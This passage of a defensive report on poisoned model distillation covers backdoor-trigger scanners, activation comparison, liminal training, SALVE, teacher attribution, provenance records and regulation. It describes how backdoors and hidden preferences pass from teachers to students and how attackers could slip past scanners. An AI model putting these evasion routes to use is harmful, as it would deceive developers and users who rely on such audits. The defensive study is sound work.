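1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
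2. Find strings that recur in this output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score their effect. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its replies become less random, and they differ sharply from its usual ones.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

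The scanner needs the teacher's files but no further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the clean models, but 13 are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

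The scanner can propose triggers without advance knowledge of the attacker's aim. But the final step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a developer worried about a political slant would need a third.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss some kinds of trigger. The scanner also tests only unbroken strings, so it would probably miss a trigger made of a few common words scattered through a prompt, and triggers of this kind have passed readily to students. Other triggers have no particular wording. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length, which an earlier scanner called BAIT failed to detect. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is spread over a conversation. It also cites attacks triggered by fine-tuning the model, which developers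 would do anyway if they adapt a teacher before using it.

### Comparing the teacher with a clean model

Some triggers are topics or attitudes rather than strings. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for these by comparing the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The developer then gives both models a wider range of prompts and calculates

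score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

where the sum runs over the layers of the network. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the clean model did not learn to copy.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the method gave the top rank to one that only mentioned Harry Potter, so a developer could have learned the trigger's topic without knowing what to look for. But Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a search through ordinary prompts might be harder. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that other methods based on a model's internals reconstructed such triggers in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

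This approach complements Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a backdoor they had trained themselves, which is a problem for the scanner. Their method works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to a meaningless password. A developer who has the weights can run both checks, although Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires training a full model for each audit.

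Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the suspect to resemble the clean model. In one version, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48% and moved the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 31st. Their conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour seems too optimistic, because a backdoor that works half the time can still be dangerous and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it. They tested this attacker on one backdoor, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

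### Choosing the channel, the base model and the mix

A practitioner can take two precautions without access to the teacher's weights, though neither stops the Phantom Transfer attack. Training the student only on the teacher's text keeps out most dormant backdoors, and starting the student from a different base model than the teacher's keeps out preferences hidden in number sequences.

A developer can also split the prompts among several teachers to dilute any one teacher's bias. In the closest experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced part of a dataset of biased number sequences with random numbers or sequences from an unbiased model. The student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal weakened as the biased share fell. Nobody appears to have run the same test with several independent teachers, and teachers distilled from the same model might share a bias.

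Mixing teachers may increase the risk of a backdoor. If each teacher independently has a 1% chance of supplying poisoned replies that contain a trigger, the chance that at least one of three teachers does so is about 3%. Each would supply fewer replies, but that offers little protection if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

### Holding the student near its starting point

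Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, change the training itself. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty when the student's probabilities move away from those of its starting model:

loss = cross-entropy(teacher's reply, student) + λ · KL(starting model, student)

Training makes three passes through the data. The weight λ is 1 during the first pass, then falls steadily to 0.5 at the end of the second and zero at the end of the third. The developer needs the student's weights and control of the training code, but needs only replies from the teacher. Each training step takes longer because the starting model must also process the reply.

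In the main experiments, a teacher model with a preference for one animal generated number sequences or worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Yanagisawa and colleagues removed every example that mentioned the animal, and for mathematics they also removed wrong answers. The teacher and student shared a base model. The table shows changes, in percentage points, for students trained on the worked solutions. Preference is the probability of naming the teacher's animal, averaged over training.

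| Student | Preference, standard training | Preference, liminal training | Mathematics score, standard | Mathematics score, liminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | +1.03 | −0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | +0.32 | −0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |

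On average, the method cut the change in preference from 3.32 points to 0.85 and reduced the improvement in mathematics by less than one point. But only the Gemma student acquired much of a preference in the first place, and almost a third of it remained with the method. In the Llama student, the method prevented only a very small change in preference and reduced useful learning by 7.3 points. The results on number sequences are better evidence that the method works. The largest average change there, 9.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fell to 0.1.

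Yanagisawa and colleagues also used a teacher from a different company, which solved the mathematics problems in French. Averaged over the course of standard training, the smallest Qwen student answered 74.6% of English questions in French. With liminal training the average was 5.5%, the same as before training. Liminal training raised the student's mathematics score from 29.3% to 51.8%, about a quarter less improvement than standard training, which raised it to 59.1%. Applying the penalty only during the first pass gave a better compromise, with an average of 7.3% of answers in French and a score of 56.4%. Applying it only during the last pass gave an average of 39.1% and a score of 42.0%.

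Simpler measures did not work as well. Rewording the prompts often failed to stop the preference. Freezing the early layers only partly reduced it, and freezing more of them further reduced the student's mathematical ability. Ending training once the student stopped improving did not prevent the preference either.

Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transfer harmful behaviour to these students, so they could not test whether the method prevents it. They did not test Phantom Transfer or backdoors. A backdoor could well get through, because the penalty compares the two models only on the training examples. If the full trigger never appears in those examples, the penalty cannot measure how the student would respond to it.

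### Comparing the student with its starting model

After training, a developer can ask the student and its starting model the same questions. The questions should be unrelated to the task, to reveal changes that the task does not explain. This check needs no access to the teacher, and if the student is a commercial model, ordinary customer access to both versions is enough.

Draganov and colleagues asked students questions such as what their favourite thing was, and had another language model judge whether something was off. The judge flagged every evaluation of students with a hidden preference for Reagan, but also 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. Without the second figure, a developer could not tell how strongly a flag suggests poisoning. Petri, an automated system in which one language model interrogates another, barely distinguished poisoned students from clean ones. Direct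 questions were also much less effective at detecting a preference that appeared only in response to a trigger.

A student can differ from its starting model even if nobody poisoned its training data. When Yanagisawa and colleagues trained students on replies from a teacher with no favourite animal, the students' preferences still shifted. The probability of naming an animal tended to fluctuate more if the model was already likely to name it before training. A developer should therefore train a second student on replies from a source they trust, even a weaker one, and look for changes that occur only in the first student.

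To find a hidden bias, the developer also has to ask the model about the right subject. *Distill to Detect* (Hu et al., 2026) aims to make such a bias easier to find. It first distils the suspect model into a learned cache, a set of stored activations that a model processes as if they were earlier text. The method needs access to both the suspect model and its starting version. Its experiments covered only harmless preferences for an animal or a brand name, so they provide little evidence about how well it works on backdoors.

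### Putting the trait into words

To use SALVE, Hu and colleagues' text-optimisation method, the developer does not have to guess the subject but does need the training data and the weights of a suitable model, usually the student's starting model. The developer can use it before training the student, or afterwards to investigate a strange result.

SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable lists of numbers and tunes them so that the model predicts the teacher's replies as well as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often responds with a description in ordinary language, even though the prompt contains no words. SALVE builds up this description one sentence at a time, keeping the four versions that best predict a sample of 256 training examples. It recovered a prompt describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats" from number sequences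 written by a teacher that loved cats.

SALVE can find a preference in data that barely affects the student, as it did with two Llama models. A positive result is therefore a warning about the data, not proof that the student has changed. But when Hu and colleagues diluted the biased data, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same point as the student's behaviour began to change.

A test on real preference data is more relevant to an ordinary developer. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs according to how well they agreed with an instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. The pairs did not appear related to the instruction, but training on them with DPO passed the trait to five models. For most of these models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that clearly reflected the trait. On randomly selected pairs, SALVE almost always produced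 a generic prompt. Strictly, the label-only threat model excludes this attack, because the attacker chooses which examples to include and does not change their labels.

SALVE was much less reliable when the experimenters had steered the teacher's activations instead of giving it a system prompt. In about a third of those runs, its candidates included a description that named the animal, but it selected a different one. The descriptions can also include made-up details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt meant to describe sycophancy.

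Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden effect, and they warn that a single prompt may capture only the most obvious features of a dataset. With Phantom Transfer, the most obvious feature might be that the replies are short. SALVE would also have little to detect if a backdoored teacher gave normal replies to prompts without the trigger.

### Choosing between two teachers

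Suppose a team wants a small model to answer customers' questions about insurance. The team can download an open-weight teacher from a publisher it barely knows or pay for access to a large company's closed model.

| | Open-weight teacher | Closed interface |
|---|---|---|
| Search the weights for a trigger | Possible | Impossible |
| Train on the full probabilities | Possible, but more likely to pass on a backdoor | Usually impossible |
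| Keep the teacher unchanged | Yes, by saving the files | The company can change it at any time |
| Choose each reply after seeing the prompt | The publisher cannot | The company can |
| Test the student | Possible | Possible |

If the team downloads the teacher, it should scan the weights and then train only on the teacher's text. It should also save the files so that it can repeat the scan when better scanners appear.

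The team can't inspect a closed model, so it has to trust the company that provides it. The interface usually withholds the full probabilities, which removes the riskier channel for poisoning. The team should save every prompt and reply, because it may not be able to get the same replies again.

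## What do provenance records add?

A provenance record shows who or what produced each label, when, by what procedure, and what anyone changed afterwards. A team that saves every prompt and reply has started one. A good record can show that a particular annotator or model supplied a label and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the label is right.

Suppose an annotator labels a photograph of a truck "deer", and the platform stores that label in a file with the annotator's code and the time. The platform then computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone edited a single character, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the platform signed exactly this file. If an intruder later changes a "cat" to a "dog", the check fails. The false "deer" passes because the annotator gave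 it before the platform signed the file. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, similarly warns that signed metadata attached to a media file cannot by itself establish whether the content is true.

Signed hashes are still useful after a break-in like those at Hugging Face and Fireworks AI. A company could check each dataset against a hash from before the intrusion to see whether any label had changed. It would have to store the hashes and the signing key away from the data, so that an intruder who reached the data could not replace the hashes too.

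### What to keep

The table lists the details that would help a team investigate a bad label later.

| Question | Crowd label | Teacher output |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produced it? | A code for the annotator, and the firm that supplied them | The exact model version, or a hash of its files, and the company or reseller that ran it |
| When? | Time of the answer | Time of the reply |
| In response to what? | A hash of the image or text, and the version of the instructions | The full prompt, including any system prompt |
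| How? | Any AI model the annotator used | Sampling settings, such as the temperature and random seed |
| What came back? | Every vote, including those that lost | The whole reply, including any that a filter discarded |
| What changed later? | The rule for combining votes, and each edit with the old answer and the editor | Each filter, rewrite and edit |
| What lies further back? | The source of any label copied from an older dataset | The teacher's own teachers, where known |

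The version of the instructions matters because someone who alters them can get false labels from honest annotators, as could have happened with Scale AI's editable documents. A product name is not enough to identify a teacher model, since a company can change the model behind it without telling customers.

The teacher may also have learned from another model. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is a student of DeepSeek-R1. A team that recorded only the direct teacher would not know to check its student if someone later found a problem in R1.

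### Tracing a malicious annotator

Suppose a team has three votes on each of 50,000 images, from 300 annotators who each voted on 500 randomly assigned images. The team then learns that annotator 117 took money to give false answers. The table shows three of the images this annotator voted on. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Image | Annotator 117 | Second vote | Third vote | Stored label | Without annotator 117 |
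|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deer | Truck | Truck | Truck | Truck |
| 2 | Deer | Truck | Deer | Deer | Tied |
| 3 | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat |

The team looks up all 500 images and removes annotator 117's votes. If the other annotators are honest and each mislabel about 4% of images, the two remaining votes agree on about 460 images. Those labels stay the same, because two matching votes already made a majority. On the other 40 or so, annotator 117 may have decided the label. The team gets a new vote on each of them, corrects the labels that change, and retrains the model from a starting point that predates the false labels.

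Correcting a dataset does not change the models already trained on it, so the team has to retrain them. To do that, it also needs to know which models it trained on the dataset and which student models it distilled from them.

If the team had kept only the majority labels, image 2 would be labelled "deer", and nothing would connect it to annotator 117 or show that the vote was close.

| What the team kept | Images in doubt | New votes needed |
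|---|---|---|
| Every vote, with annotator codes | About 40 | About 40 |
| Majority labels, and a list of who saw which image | 500 | 1,500 |
| Majority labels only | 50,000 | 150,000 |

If the team had kept only the majority labels, it would have to buy the whole dataset again. Storing all 150,000 votes, at 100 bytes each, takes only 15 megabytes, about a tenth of the space that the CIFAR-10 training images need.

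Methods that weight votes by reliability make the full record even more important. In the Dawid-Skene model, annotator 117's votes affect the estimated accuracy of everyone who shared an image with them, and those estimates affect the labels of images that annotator 117 never saw. To remove this influence, the team has to rerun the calculation on all the remaining votes. It can do this easily, but only if it has kept those votes.

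The votes are less helpful for finding accomplices. Annotator 117's 500 images have 1,000 votes from 299 other annotators, so each of them shares only three or four images with 117 on average. That is usually too few to tell collusion from coincidence. The team would have to look for other connections, such as accounts opened on the same day.

Someone first has to suspect annotator 117, and annotator codes can help by making a label audit more informative. If an audit flagged about 6% of all the images, as Dey and Islam's did on trucks and deer, an annotator with 500 random images would have about 30 flagged images by chance and rarely more than 45. An annotator with 80 flagged images would deserve a closer look. The team could not tell from the count whether the annotator was lying or careless, but it may not want the labels in either case. An attacker could keep each account's count low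 by spreading the false labels over more accounts.

The same kind of search works for labels from a teacher model. If a provider announces that intruders tampered with one version of its model for a week, a team that recorded the model version and time of each reply can remove the affected replies and retrain the student. If the team stored only the text, it would have to discard everything from that provider or accept the risk.

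### Subcontractors, borrowed accounts and privacy

An annotator code identifies an account, which its owner may lend or sell. A sudden change in speed or working hours might reveal the new user, but the platform would have to monitor every annotator more closely, including the honest ones, to notice it.

Subcontracting can remove the worker codes. If a labelling firm passes work to a smaller one, the developer may receive 10,000 labels under a single company name, and one malicious worker would then make all of them suspect. A contract can require every firm in the chain to supply a stable code for each worker, but the developer still has to trust the firms to assign the codes honestly. Resellers of access to AI models create a similar problem, because the developer can record only which model it ordered, not which one it received.

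Detailed records also reveal a lot about workers. The times of their answers show when they work and rest, and their choices between political answers may show what they believe. The team in the example needed to know only that the same account had cast those 500 votes, not annotator 117's name. So the platform can keep the list that links codes to names and give the developer only the codes. Deleting the list after payment would protect workers better, but it would make it harder to bar a dishonest annotator who returned under a new account.

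### Documentation, bills of materials and signatures

Several tools record provenance for a whole dataset or model instead of for each label. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to document how a crowd annotated a dataset, with particular attention to the annotators' identities. This can help later users judge whose preferences the preference labels represent. But a team cannot use a description of the whole crowd to identify the 500 images that one annotator saw, so it also needs the individual votes.

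Software companies use a bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components, to find which products contain a faulty part. An AI developer can similarly list the datasets, base model and teachers behind each model. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular teacher, a company with 40 models can search its lists instead of questioning 40 teams. The search will miss any component that a supplier left off the list.

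NSA advises developers to track the training data behind successive models, and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. This certification is a weak assurance because it covers only known problems, so a supplier who has never looked for poisoned labels can sign it in good faith.

Publishers can also sign a model's weight files. A developer who checks the signature after downloading can detect whether someone altered the copy on a hosting site. But the signature will still be valid if the publisher planted a backdoor before signing. The backdoored teachers in the distillation experiments would all have passed this check if their makers had signed them.

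### Working out who taught a student

When the records are missing, a developer may be able to infer a student model's teacher from the student's writing. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested this on students trained to summarise, answer questions and follow instructions. Comparing short runs of words was unreliable. Grammatical patterns, such as article-adjective-noun-verb ("the old truck stopped"), were more informative because students tended to use the same ones as their teachers. The method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so it is little help if the developer has no idea which model the teacher might be.

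*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method picked the correct teacher from ten candidates for all seven models released by other developers, even though the details of their training were largely unknown. Seven is a small sample, and a method that was wrong one time in three would still have about a 6% chance of getting seven independent cases right. These cases were also not very independent, because the correct teacher was DeepSeek-R1 every time. The test therefore shows that the method can recognise models distilled from R1, but not how often it would confuse two other teachers.

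The method's accuracy also fell to zero, below the 10% expected from random guessing, when it had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. Some closed models show customers only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so the method may not work for the teachers that a developer is least able to inspect.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a more detailed method that traces individual sentences in a student's reasoning to the teacher or to the student's own earlier abilities. When the researchers substituted a false teacher, the sentences the method attributed to it had the lowest probability in the student's output. They conclude that the method can identify the true teacher "to some extent", and they leave separating several teachers' contributions to future work.

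A teacher's owner can make identification easier by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that depends on a secret key. In the *Watermark Basins* experiment, students trained on watermarked reasoning did about as well on two mathematics tests as a student trained on ordinary reasoning, so a developer would see no drop in performance that suggested a watermark. Because the owner holds the key, watermarking helps companies find unauthorised students more than it helps a developer check where a model came from.

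### What official texts require or advise

The US guidance is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guide recommends a signed database that people can add to but not overwrite. Whoever changes an entry should sign the change, and the developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, the developer should stop training and audit the whole database. A team that followed this advice could trace annotator 117, provided it stored the raw votes as well as the final labels.

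Some of the guide's other advice is less suited to backdoors. NSA suggests that abrupt and dramatic changes in a system are more likely to come from an attack, and gradual ones from ordinary changes in its inputs, but a dormant backdoor may cause neither kind of change. The guide also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues found that this offers little protection when the poison contains a distinctive trigger phrase.

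NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is also voluntary. It gives developers a common vocabulary for poisoning but does not specify which records to keep.

China has a much more specific text on annotation, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). This national standard from the country's market regulator took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists data poisoning among the problems it addresses. An organisation that runs annotation work should:

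- keep logs detailed enough for an investigator to trace the history of the data
- give annotation and review of the same task to different people
- keep a record when an arbitrator settles a disagreement between annotators
- record both annotators, both answers and both times whenever someone corrects a label
- withdraw access from annotators who leave or lose their qualification because of a security problem.

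To test the logs, an assessor performs typical actions on the platform and checks whether accurate entries appear. These requirements cover much of what a team needs to trace a dishonest annotator. They are less useful for teacher outputs. If a generative model helps with annotation, the standard requires the tool to comply with relevant laws, but it doesn't require anyone to record the model's version or prompts.

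The standard's quality limits would not stop a small attack either. The organisation must discard a batch of safety-related labels if more than 5% of them fail the final check, but Pathmanathan and colleagues' most selective attack poisoned only 0.5% of the preferences. Reviewers also have to look for problems other than poisoning. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the 2024 draft by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that "safety" there included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

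Tech Jacks Solutions, a company that publishes compliance guides, lists the annotation standard as recommended, not mandatory. The standard may still have some influence because, according to another CSET translation, China's general standard for generative AI services refers to it. That general standard supports official work on registering and testing AI services. A companion standard on training data requires developers to record sources, including web addresses and the names of datasets and organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*.

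The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text of these duties as it stood in July 2026. Developers will need suitable practices covering where their data comes from and how it is prepared, including annotation and labelling. The data will also have to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 10 does not specify what to record about each label, so a developer might be able to comply without keeping every annotator's vote.

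Article 15 requires developers to address data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components where appropriate, according to *What Article 15 actually asks for* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. False crowd labels fit the description of data poisoning. A hostile teacher's replies probably do too, since the developer trains on them.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules from August 2026. They will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They will apply to systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety rules, from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

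The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. A customer might learn from this summary what kinds of data went into a teacher model, but it is too general for tracing individual labels.

For a developer who buys labels, the most useful provision may be the EU's amended Article 25 (available on EUR-Lex). It requires the developer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply tools, services or processes for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will provide. If a labelling service falls under this rule, the developer could use the agreement to obtain raw votes and annotator codes. The rule exempts most tools, services and components that are free to the public under an open-source licence, so a developer who downloads free labels may have no such agreement to rely on.
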